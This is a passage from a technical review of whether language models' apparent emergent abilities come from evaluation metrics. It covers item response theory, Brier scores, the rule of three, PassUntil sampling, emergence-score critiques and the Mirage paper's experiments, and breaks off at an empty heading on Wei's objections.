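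Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives a softer version of the same picture. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply it to 6,612 training snapshots of models with up to 1 billion parameters and 37,682 multiple-choice questions. They give each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty z and a discrimination d, which sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted result on a question is

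$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d(\theta - z)}}$$

and the predicted benchmark score is the average of these curves. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

When Truong and colleagues fitted the curves to the probability of the correct option, the standard deviation of difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and 0.55 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Both spreads are small compared with the width of a single question's curve. With d = 1, the predicted probability takes 4.4 units of ability to rise from 10% to 90%. Unless each question's curve is much steeper than that, average probability on either test would rise gradually even if all the questions were equally hard. On BoolQ, they found no usable trend with their method, which they attribute to the questions being so alike that each one reveals little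 about a model's ability.

The way a test presents its options also changes the curve. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* contrasts ranking statements by likelihood with asking the model, using 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. In a check on 51 models, the researchers scored the options by likelihood but showed the model the question and the list of options. Accuracy then rose with size in much the same way as when they asked the model. Scoring by likelihood therefore does not by itself make the curve gentle; the difference is whether the model sees the options side by side. When ranking separate statements, nearly all the models had almost no gap in average per-token likelihood between their first and second choices, so small differences in wording could easily change the order.

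### How much predictability the rivals remove

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues wanted to know why researchers can predict loss well but often fail to predict benchmark scores. They tested five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For some families they compared finished models of different sizes, and for others snapshots of one model during training. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

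For each question, they computed the rank correlation between compute and score across the models in a family, using as the score first the log-likelihood of the correct option and then each quantity that evaluators compute from it. A correlation of 1 means that the score improves every time compute increases, and a correlation near 0 means that the score has almost no consistent tendency to rise or fall with compute.

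On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was log-likelihood. Converting log-likelihood to probability left the rank correlations unchanged, since it keeps the models in the same order. After the probabilities were rescaled over the offered options, only about 40% of questions were still above 0.75. Switching from these rescaled probabilities to the Brier score made little or no difference, but switching to accuracy lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Across benchmarks, model families and several ways of summarising the correlations, the full ordering from log-likelihood down to accuracy held at least 82% of the time.

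The largest loss on ARC Challenge therefore comes before answers are scored as 0 or 1. The rescaled probability is continuous and differs from the raw probability only because it includes the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probability of the wrong options tends to rise with that of the correct one as compute increases, but for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

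This joint rise suggests another way to interpret the 90% figure. A larger model may learn what an answer to a science question usually looks like, which would make all four options more probable. The log-likelihood of the correct option would then improve steadily, even if the model were no better at telling the options apart. Rescaling removes the part of the improvement that the options share, so some of the predictability lost at this step may have come from that shared part and not from a better ability to choose the right answer.

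The further drop from rescaled probability to accuracy is weaker evidence, because scoring each answer as 0 or 1 limits how high the correlation can be. If only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly, the rank correlation with compute is 0.58. Even when the four largest models are right and the four smallest are wrong, it is only 0.87. Some questions therefore fall below 0.75 under accuracy even though the models switch from wrong to right just once as compute increases. Rescaled probability and the Brier score can both reach a perfect correlation.

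Correlation is also an indirect measure of predictability. A score that falls and then rises along a regular curve can be easy to predict despite a low correlation, and a score that always rises can do so at an unpredictable rate. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues had results from whole model families but did not test forecasts of larger models from smaller ones. Their results show that the wrong options weaken the link between score and compute on individual questions, but not how much this harms forecasts of a benchmark's average.

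### Why the movements do not average out

Over a large test, a rival's gains in probability on some questions can cancel its losses on others, leaving its average probability unchanged. The effects on accuracy and the Brier score need not cancel, because neither metric is linear in the probabilities of the wrong options.

Suppose a test has 300 four-option questions, and the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.40 on all of them. If every rival has 0.20, accuracy is 100%. Now suppose the rivals on each question have 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, rotated so that each value appears in each rival position on 100 questions. The average probability in each position is still 0.20, but accuracy is zero. Raising a rival from 0.20 to 0.45 on one question makes the model's answer wrong, and lowering a rival from 0.20 to 0.10 on another doesn't make up for it, because the model already had that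 question right.

Shifting probability among the rivals can also help the model. If the correct option has 0.30 and one rival has 0.50, spreading that rival's probability over the other rivals turns a wrong answer into a right one. The effect of a shift depends on whether any rival was close in probability to the correct option, and an average over the whole test does not show this.

In the first case, the Brier score always rises. If the rivals start with equal probabilities and then move apart by amounts that add up to zero, the sum of their squared probabilities rises by the sum of the squared movements. In the example, the movements are 0.25, −0.10 and −0.15. Their squares add up to 0.095, which is the increase in the score from 0.48 to 0.575.

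Anyone forecasting accuracy therefore needs to know how the margin varies from question to question. The margin is the log-likelihood of the correct option minus that of its strongest rival, so the model is right when the margin is positive. If the margins on a test are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, accuracy is 84%. If a larger model's margins have mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1.0, its accuracy is only 73%, despite the higher mean.

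A test's average accuracy can still change smoothly with scale, even while individual questions flip back and forth, if the mean and the spread of the margins both change gradually. Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and found smooth trends in average accuracy across twelve benchmarks, not all of them multiple choice. Most of the continuous scores they tried, including the Brier score, tracked average accuracy closely, with a fitted curve explaining over 95% of the variation. They used one training recipe and mostly one mixture of data, which probably kept the spread of the margins steadier than it would be across unrelated models. They caution that a benchmark's trend depends heavily on its mix of questions.

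Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues propose predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. This might work because the probabilities of correct and wrong options rise together, but the researchers leave open whether anyone can fit these trends accurately enough, given how widely the probabilities scatter.

### Continuous but hard to predict

Replacing accuracy with the Brier score removes the sudden switch from wrong to right on each question. The 2023 *Mirage* paper used this replacement to argue that one of LaMDA's jumps came from the metric. But the Brier score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options, so it can be hard to predict even though it is continuous. On ARC Challenge, the Brier score tracked compute hardly better than the rescaled probability did, and much less closely than log-likelihood.

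*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found the same divide when measuring how much language models gain from retrieval, which means giving the model relevant documents along with the question. Retrieval helped smaller and less heavily trained models most when judged by the likelihood of the correct answer alone, but larger and more heavily trained models most when judged by the Brier score or the error rate. This reversal appeared on five of the six benchmarks compared. Only the Brier score is continuous, but it agreed with the error rate, and both take the rival answers into account.

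The most predictable score is not always the most useful for choosing training data. *DataDecide* (2025) tested which scores from small training runs best identify the data that will give a larger model higher accuracy. When the small runs used little compute, the plain probability of the correct option usually did at least as well as any other score. Once they used at least a tenth of the larger model's compute, accuracy and continuous scores that penalise probability on wrong options tended to do better. Plain probability sometimes became a worse guide as compute increased.

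## Success rates too small for an ordinary test

The formulas so far give expected scores, which an evaluator could measure exactly only with unlimited questions. A real test has a few dozen or a few thousand questions, so a model that rarely succeeds will often get none right.

### How much a score of zero can hide

The resolution of an evaluation is the smallest success rate, or difference in success rate, that it can detect. If a model answers each question correctly with probability P, independently of the others, it gets all n questions wrong with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that a score of zero leaves reasonably open:

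$$P_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. With 200 questions the limit is 1.5%, so a test of that size cannot reliably distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds 1.5% of the time.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety researchers use it when a trial records no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns that a trial without cases does not prove that the drug never causes the effect.

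Exact match produces rates this low even on short answers. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.3, it gets a five-token answer right with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. It then scores zero on a 200-question test 61% of the time. Otherwise it scores at least 0.5%, the value of one question, which is twice its true rate. A weaker model with a per-token probability of 0.2 gets only 0.03% of answers right. The first model succeeds nearly eight times as often, but both score zero in 58% of comparisons. An evaluator needs about 1,230 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the better model succeed at least once, and about 10,000 to estimate its success rate with a standard error of one-fifth of that rate.

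The usual error bar fails here too, because evaluators often compute it from the standard error √(S(1 − S)/n), where S is the observed score and n is the number of questions. When S = 0, this is zero for any n. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend other intervals, such as the Wilson score interval. For zero successes in 200 attempts, the Wilson interval is 0 to 1.9%. They also point out that many specialised benchmarks are small. By the exact formula, if a model solves none of 15 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, its true success rate could still be as high as 18%. If it fails all 75 data-science contests in MLE-bench, the rate could be as high as 3.9%.

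Bowyer and colleagues also warn about questions that share a passage of text, since a model that answers one correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly. In an extreme case, 200 questions come in 20 groups of ten, and a model gets either all or none of each group right. The test then amounts to only 20 independent trials, and a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

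### When guessing hides a small gain

Multiple-choice tests rarely produce scores of zero, but they make small gains even harder to detect. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its expected score is 25.75%, compared with 25% for guessing on every question. On 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, four times the 0.75-point difference. Even with 12,800 questions, an evaluator would have only about a 50% chance of distinguishing this model from one that only guesses, at the usual 5% significance level. If the model had to write its answers instead, and guesses never succeeded, 300 questions would give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

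Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance when fitting their curves, because those scores were too variable. Their rescaling, which sets chance to zero, does not solve this problem because it stretches the noise as much as the signal.

### Sampling until an answer passes

An evaluator can improve resolution by adding questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with GPT-3's arithmetic test, or by drawing many answers to each question. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, took the second approach. In a pilot with four small models, they found that most questions on two BIG-bench tasks had at least one correct answer among 10,000 samples. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows on each question:

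1. Sample an answer from the model and check at once whether it passes.
2. Keep sampling until r answers have passed or the number of samples reaches a cap.
3. Record the number of samples, K, and estimate the success rate as r/K.

Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped K at 100,000 on most tasks and 10,000 on a coding task. They averaged the estimates over all the questions. A question with no pass in 100,000 samples still counts as zero, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.003% on its success rate.

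The estimate r/K is a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that it is the success rate that makes the observed K most probable. For the r-th pass to come on sample K, the last sample must pass and the other r − 1 passes can fall anywhere before it. The probability of this is

$$\binom{K-1}{r-1} P^r (1-P)^{K-r}$$

The derivative of its logarithm with respect to P is r/P − (K − r)/(1 − P), which is zero at P = r/K.

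A maximum-likelihood estimate can still be wrong on average. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate averages 0.69%, because a lucky pass on the first or second sample gives an estimate of 100% or 50%. With r = 2 it averages 0.20%. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) traces the sampling scheme to 1945 and gives (r − 1)/(K − 1) as the unbiased estimate. For r of 3 or more, the mean squared error of this estimate divided by P² stays below 1/(r − 2), however small P is. An evaluator who wants a typical error of at most 20% of P can therefore choose r = 27. That takes 27/P samples on average, or 27,000 at a true rate of 0.1%, compared with 1,000 when r = 1. Hu and colleagues kept r small to save computation.

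Stopping at the first pass works better for estimating the logarithm of the success rate. van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, show that it allows an unbiased estimate of ln P, which no fixed number of samples can give. The estimate is

$$-\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)$$

so a first pass on the fifth sample gives −2.08. The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k samples all fail, which has probability (1 − P)ᵏ. Adding up (1 − P)ᵏ/k over all k gives −ln P, so the estimate is right on average.

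Hu and colleagues defend sampling over computing the chance of the reference answer directly from the model's probabilities. They argue that a question may have many correct answers, as a programming problem does, and that a model can write even a single answer in several ways. With GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, at least three token sequences spell "123".

PassUntil does not suit multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses on a four-option question passes about 25% of the time. More samples would measure that rate more precisely, but they would not separate knowledge from luck. Hu and colleagues therefore restrict the method to tasks on which guessing never succeeds.

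With enough samples, a model can pass questions by luck even on some open-ended tasks. In Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task, the model names a film from a row of emojis. Hu and colleagues passed any output that contained the title, so a model could pass by accident if the film was called "It". They removed 9 of 50 questions because the titles were common words, and found that large and small models had passed those questions about equally often. They also removed 3 of 50 questions from Date Understanding, a task about working out dates, because the model could copy the answer from the question.

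The method has infinite resolution only with unlimited computing power, because r passes take r/P samples on average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies rare harmful outputs and describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible at rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It covers a technique that expresses the rare probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ might consist of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage has happened.

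### Four predictions for a larger model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on program code and the other on a mixture of code and general text. They used the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of the 2.4-billion model. They applied the exact-match law under a falling loss, success rate = e^(−cN^(−α)), where c now applies to the whole answer.

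They fitted it in two ways. The simpler was to average the success rates over all questions and fit one curve to the averages. The other was to fit a curve to each question and average the predictions, which allows for differences in difficulty. On one problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, the three smallest models never passed, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed only 0.8% of the time.

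All the rates they list for these two problems are multiples of 1/1,600, and one of them is 0.796875, which is not 1 or 2 divided by any whole number. So at least for these problems, they seem to have drawn a fixed number of samples instead of stopping at the first or second pass.

The hardest questions had too few passes to fit a curve. For these, Hu and colleagues predicted the larger model's loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relation between loss and success on easier questions. The per-question predictions therefore depend on test loss as well as sampling.

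| Task and training data | One curve for all questions | One curve per question | Measured | Error of the per-question prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 0.06550 | 0.05987 | 0.05990 | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 0.05191 | 0.04402 | 0.04279 | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.00377 | 0.00352 | 0.00346 | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.002381 | 0.003112 | 0.002608 | +19% |

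The abstract highlights the first result, but its 0.05% error is probably partly luck, because the same method was off by 2.9% on the same problems with the other series. On Emoji Movie, the per-question method was off by 19%, while the single curve's prediction was 9% too low.

These are also short extrapolations. The predicted model has about 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used in the fit and took about 2.5 times as much compute to train. On Emoji Movie it succeeds only 0.26% of the time, so it would score zero on an ordinary test of those 41 questions about 90% of the time. Hu and colleagues have shown that performance on this task was improving steadily while an ordinary test would have recorded no improvement, but they have not shown that the same curve predicts the steep rise at larger sizes.

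In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) extrapolated success rates over a wider range. They trained nine models of up to 70 billion parameters and used the eight smaller ones to predict the largest one's performance on eight benchmarks. With 100 trials for the smaller models, the predictions missed by 5.02 percentage points on average and by 8.80 at worst. PassUntil can draw a thousand times as many samples, so this was not a full test of it. Xu and colleagues also object that PassUntil takes a great deal of computation and predicts a model's performance only when it samples its answers, not when it takes the most probable token.

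Their own formula adds a term for guessing, g, and a floor under the loss, c:

$$\text{accuracy} = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b} - c}$$

where C is training compute and a and b are fitted constants. On BBH, a collection of hard BIG-bench tasks, leaving out g raised the final error of their method from 0.47 to 11.65 percentage points.

### Reading the shape of the curve

Almost any improving success rate looks flat and then steep on an ordinary chart if it starts low enough. Hu and colleagues therefore take logarithms of the success rate S twice, which makes the simple law a straight line:

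$$F = \ln(-\ln S) = \ln c - \alpha \ln N$$

F falls as the model improves, and its downward slope against ln N is α, the speed of growth. The line flattens if growth slows relative to the law and steepens if growth speeds up, which Hu and colleagues call "accelerated emergence".

This invented example shows three families of models that start from the same success rate. Each cell gives the success rate, then F.

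| Parameters | Simple law | Two steps, both needed | Best of two routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.03%, 2.08 | 0.03%, 2.08 | 0.03%, 2.08 |
| 1 billion | 1.8%, 1.39 | 9.1%, 0.88 | 1.8%, 1.39 |
| 10 billion | 14%, 0.69 | 35%, 0.04 | 45%, −0.22 |
| 100 billion | 37%, 0.00 | 60%, −0.69 | 92%, −2.53 |

In the first family, the total loss on the answer starts at 8 and halves with every tenfold increase in size, so F always falls by 0.69. In the second, the answer needs two steps that each start with a loss of 4. With every tenfold increase in size, the loss on one step halves and the loss on the other falls tenfold, so F falls by 1.20, then 0.84, then 0.72.

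Hu and colleagues prove that needing several steps can never make the line steeper, as long as each step follows the simple law. The losses on the steps add up, so if step i has a remaining loss of kᵢ = cᵢN^(−αᵢ), then F = ln Σkᵢ. Differentiating gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\ln N} = -\frac{\sum \alpha_i k_i}{\sum k_i}, \qquad \frac{d^2F}{d(\ln N)^2} = \frac{\sum \alpha_i^2 k_i}{\sum k_i} - \left(\frac{\sum \alpha_i k_i}{\sum k_i}\right)^2 \ge 0$$

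The speed of growth is an average of the exponents, weighted by how much loss remains on each step. The second derivative is the variance of the exponents under the same weights, and a variance cannot be negative. As the model grows, loss shrinks sooner on the fast-improving steps, so the slow steps account for most of what remains and growth slows to their speed. If all steps have the same exponent, the line stays straight. A floor under the loss acts like a step with an exponent of zero, so it can only slow growth.

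The third family in the table has two alternative ways of reaching the answer. On one route, the loss starts at 8 and halves with every tenfold increase in size. On the other it starts at 80, which makes success practically impossible, but falls tenfold each time. If the model always uses the better route, then

$$F = \min_i\,(\ln c_i - \alpha_i \ln N)$$

Each route is a straight line and F follows whichever is lowest, so F can only switch to steeper lines as N grows, which is the second theorem. Hu and colleagues describe the rule as majority voting among "circuits", or parts of the network that do a particular computation, but their formula uses only the most successful circuit.

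The second route has no visible effect on the success rate until it takes over. A forecaster with only the 100-million and 1-billion parameter models would see identical results in the first and third families. Extending the straight line would predict 37% at 100 billion parameters, but the third family reaches 92%.

### Faster growth on unusual tasks

Hu and colleagues looked for such curves on eight BIG-bench tasks in which the model must work out an unfamiliar pattern from four examples. In one, it must turn 2015-10-22 into !10!22!2015!, and in another, follow examples of false arithmetic such as 10 − 10 = 20. They scored answers by string match and allowed up to 100,000 samples per question.

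On five of the eight tasks, F fell faster as the models grew. The other three had no usable estimates for one or two model sizes because small models never passed. Among these three, the arithmetic task seemed to get harder for larger models, and a text-reversal task showed slightly slowing growth.

The five curves are evidence that multi-step scoring does not fully explain jumps. The p^L law explains why exact match stays near zero for so long, but PassUntil can measure success rates far too small for an ordinary test to detect. If exact match rose late only because a model must get several tokens right, those rates should follow a straight line or one that flattens. On these tasks the line steepens, so either the chance of getting a single step right grows faster than the simple law allows, or something other than a chain of steps is involved.

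The evidence for multiple routes is much weaker. A curve that combines two routes fitted the five tasks better than a straight line, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, and each task has at most seven data points. Hu and colleagues did not look for the routes inside the networks, and they call their own check of the mechanism superficial. They fitted the curves to existing results and did not use them to predict a larger model's performance. The largest model had 2.4 billion parameters, and each task had only 20 questions. All five tasks used the same few models, so one model that was unusually weak or strong for its size could bend all five curves in the same way.

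Differences in difficulty between questions could also produce the steepening. Suppose the smallest model has a loss of 0.5 on 2 of 20 questions and 8 on the other 18, and every loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size, so that each question follows the simple law exactly. The average success rate rises from 6% to 9%, 21% and 43%, and F falls by 0.17, then 0.41, then 0.60. The average rises faster at each step because the hard questions contribute almost nothing at first and later account for most of the gain.

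*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a related result for repeated attempts at a problem. If enough problems in a benchmark have success rates near zero, the benchmark average can follow a different law from every individual problem. Hu and colleagues fitted curves only to the averages on the eight tasks, reasoning that each task tests one skill and its questions may not differ much in difficulty. With 20 questions per task, a few easy ones would make that assumption false. Fitting a separate curve to each question, as they did on HumanEval, would show whether the acceleration still appears.

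## The argument that emergent abilities come from the metric

In a preprint of 28 April 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues combined the effects of exact match, multiple-choice scoring and small tests into one explanation of emergent abilities. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

Newer models have long since replaced the ones they studied, but the dispute continues. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that nonlinear metrics largely cause the apparent jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases. Havlík's *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the debate about metrics misses the main issue, which is how simple components acting together produce abilities that none of them has alone.

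### The argument step by step

Schaeffer and colleagues reason as follows:

1. As the models in a family get larger, their error rate per token falls smoothly, continuously and predictably.
2. The metrics under which researchers reported jumps convert this error rate into a score in a nonlinear or discontinuous way.
3. Many tests have too few questions to register the low success rates that these metrics give small models.
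4. Researchers have tested few large models, so their charts have few points in the region where the score rises.
5. The reported jumps may therefore come from the analysis and not from any abrupt change in the models.

According to this argument, emergent abilities come mainly from the metric and secondarily from small tests. The second and third steps follow from the arithmetic in the previous sections, and the fourth is easy to check on any chart. The argument depends most on the first step, which is an empirical claim. The main support for that step is the scaling laws, but these describe general text. The argument does not apply to any task on which the error rate falls abruptly.

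Even if the first four steps are true, they show only that jumps could appear without an abrupt change in the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran several tests to find out whether the published jumps arose this way.

### Scoring GPT-3's arithmetic twice

Earlier papers had used GPT-3's arithmetic as a leading example of emergence, and outside researchers could query the models. The GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI offered in March 2023 came in four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the models two worked examples and then asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers.

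"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same outputs by accuracy (exact match) and by token edit distance. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy showed the familiar jump as model size increased, while edit distance improved steadily. Because the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves can only come from the scoring.

They then generated more test questions to measure low accuracies more precisely. Even the smallest model scored above chance on both tasks, which contradicts the claim that small models lack the ability, at least if lacking it means that they succeed only by luck.

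Berti and colleagues are not convinced that the jump disappears. They point out that several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that a model which answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 is only one token away from the right answer but wrong by 7,000. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) makes the same criticism and warns that metrics which ignore the structure of a task can confound claims about emergence. These objections show that a smooth edit-distance curve is weak evidence that the ability to add grows smoothly, but they don't show that a better measure of arithmetic would jump.

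Berti and colleagues also object that Schaeffer and colleagues changed the vertical axis, plotting the first accuracy results on a linear scale and the results with more test data on a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. This makes small models' occasional successes visible, but a smooth curve on such an axis is poor evidence that a steep rise has disappeared. As Berti and colleagues read the chart, accuracy on longer answers still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model.

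The exact-match formula does not easily explain a rise that large. The 175-billion-parameter model is about 26 times the size of the next-largest model. For exact match to rise from 10% to 95% over that range, the total loss on the answer would have to fall about 45-fold. That requires an exponent of about 1.2, far above the 0.076 for general text. As with GPT-3's subtraction scores, either the loss fell unusually fast or the formula's assumptions do not hold.

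The experiment also included no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so neither metric could show whether progress within that range was gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues judged the fit to their mathematical model by its general shape, and Berti and colleagues fault them for giving no error bounds or statistical tests. Predicting the largest model's accuracy from the other three would have been a stricter test.

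### Counting jumps in BIG-bench

Most of the other models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results from BIG-bench. They reasoned that jumps caused by metrics should cluster under a few metrics, while a real ability should produce a jump under every reasonable metric for the same task and model family.

To find jumps automatically, they used the "breakthroughness" indicator from BIG-bench and called it the emergence score. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the scores of a family's models on one task, from the smallest model to the largest. Then

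$$\text{emergence score} = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}$$

The sign is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest score does. The numerator is the total range of scores, and the denominator is the size of a typical change in score from one model to the next. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a companion indicator, linearity, which has the same form but uses the mean instead of the median. One huge step raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so a curve with a single jump has high breakthroughness and low linearity.

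Berti and colleagues report that the cut-off for emergence was a score of 100, which they consider too strict. Their example is a family of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100, and its square root is 10. Dividing the 85-point range between the lowest and highest scores by 10 gives an emergence score of 8.5. This is far below the cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

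Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also count as emergent, but their own example would fail that standard too. A few other invented families show that the problem is more with the formula than with the cut-off.

| Test scores, smallest model to largest (%) | Range | Typical step | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Ten models rising evenly from 5 to 95 | 90 | 10 | 9 |
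| 25, 27, 24, 90 | 66 | 3 | 22 |
| 5, 5.2, 5.8, 90 | 85 | 0.6 | 142 |
| 25, 25.01, 25.02, 27 | 2 | 0.01 | 200 |

A straight line always scores one less than the number of models, so ten models that improve at a steady rate score 9, which is higher than the score for Berti and colleagues' visible jump. A single cut-off is therefore not comparable across families with different numbers of models. The last family in the table gets the highest score for a gain of two percentage points, because the formula measures the range relative to the typical step and ignores the range's absolute size.

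Sampling noise also affects the emergence score. In the third family, the smaller models guess on a 200-question, four-option test, and the largest reaches 90%. The small models' results vary by about three points through luck alone, which is enough to keep the emergence score at 22. If all the small models score exactly zero on a test, the typical step is zero and the emergence score has no finite value.

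With this method, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible emergence under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. The five include exact match, multiple-choice accuracy and ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures how much a model's text overlaps with reference texts. A lower cut-off could have included more metrics.

Schaeffer and colleagues knew that the score only suggests emergence, so they also used labels that Wei, who holds the opposing view, had assigned by hand. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 BIG-bench tasks as emergent. In the hand-labelled data, emergence appears under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that exact match and multiple-choice accuracy account for over 92% of the cases. If each of the 67 tasks counts once, those two metrics would account for 62 tasks, or 92.5%. Stanford HAI's news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent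 Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) gives the number of metrics as 29, but the preprint and the published paper both give 39.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric. If the two metrics score 180 of 200 tasks, and 30% of tasks show a jump whatever the metric, then 54 of the 60 jumps, or 90%, would fall under those two metrics even though the metrics caused none of them. The count of 39 is similarly weak because it gives specialised metrics, such as a gender-minority bias score, the same weight as exact match.

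Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-bench often scores one task under several metrics, so a jump that appeared under all of them would have shown up in more than a few metrics. Comparing metrics on the same task would give the most direct evidence. Wei and colleagues did this for three tasks in 2022 and got a result that went against Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, which Wei later used as one of his objections.

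Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some jumps are probably due to chance, because BIG-bench's tasks, metrics and model families give roughly a million combinations. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, the total is closer to 90,000, and most tasks use only a few of the metrics. Chance could still explain small jumps on short tests, but it cannot explain a rise from near zero to 80% on thousands of arithmetic questions.

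### LaMDA under the Brier score

BIG-bench had published the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped, and the jumps disappeared when they replaced accuracy with the Brier score.

This is a small sample. Berti and colleagues count three tasks and say that one of them, matching Swahili proverbs with English ones, did not jump under accuracy, which leaves two. Wei's list, however, includes that task among LaMDA's emergent abilities. The selection also favours the result, because some of the jumps in tasks picked for jumping under one metric will be partly noise and will tend to shrink under any other metric.

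Wei and colleagues had plotted the average log-likelihood that LaMDA models gave to the correct and wrong options on three multiple-choice tasks. They found that the two curves separate at about the model size where accuracy rises substantially. So the models' probabilities, and not only their scores, began to favour the right answers at that size. However, one of the tasks has only 32 questions, and a gap between two curves can open gradually.

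The Brier result also does not hold for every multiple-choice test. Du and colleagues still found a tipping point on MMLU and C-Eval under both the Brier score and the probability of the correct option.

### Making jumps in vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to produce jumps on purpose. They chose image tasks because they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in vision models.

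In one experiment, they trained small autoencoders on CIFAR100, a set of natural images. An autoencoder compresses an image through a narrow layer of units, the bottleneck, and then tries to reconstruct it. As the bottleneck widened, the average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images whose squared error falls below a cut-off c:

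$$\text{Reconstruction}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n\rVert^2 < c\right]$$

Here N is the number of test images, xₙ is an image, x̂ₙ is its reconstruction, and the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. When c was 0.003 or 0.004, the smooth improvement turned into a jump.

The result depends on where the cut-off is and how similar the images' errors are. Suppose the average error falls from 0.005 to 0.003, the cut-off is 0.004, and errors follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.0005, the share of images that pass rises from 2% to 98%. If the standard deviation is 0.002, the share rises only from 31% to 69%.

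In the other two experiments, transformers learned to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, and convolutional networks learned to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. Accuracy on single images rose smoothly with network size. When a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group of up to five correctly, the curve looked like that of an emergent ability. With the convolutional networks, this effect was stronger when the chart included only a few network sizes.

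These experiments leave little doubt that a metric can make a network's score jump even when its underlying performance improves smoothly. They also undercut part of the argument, because the smooth baseline was single-image accuracy, which scores each image 1 or 0, just as multiple-choice accuracy scores each question. Here, as in the multiple-choice tests, scoring each item as all or nothing is not enough to create a jump.

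According to Stanford HAI, vision models showed no emergence because vision researchers do not use the harsh metrics common in language research. But accuracy is also a standard metric in image classification, so something else must explain the difference between the two fields, such as the long answers that language tasks often require.

### Wei's objections

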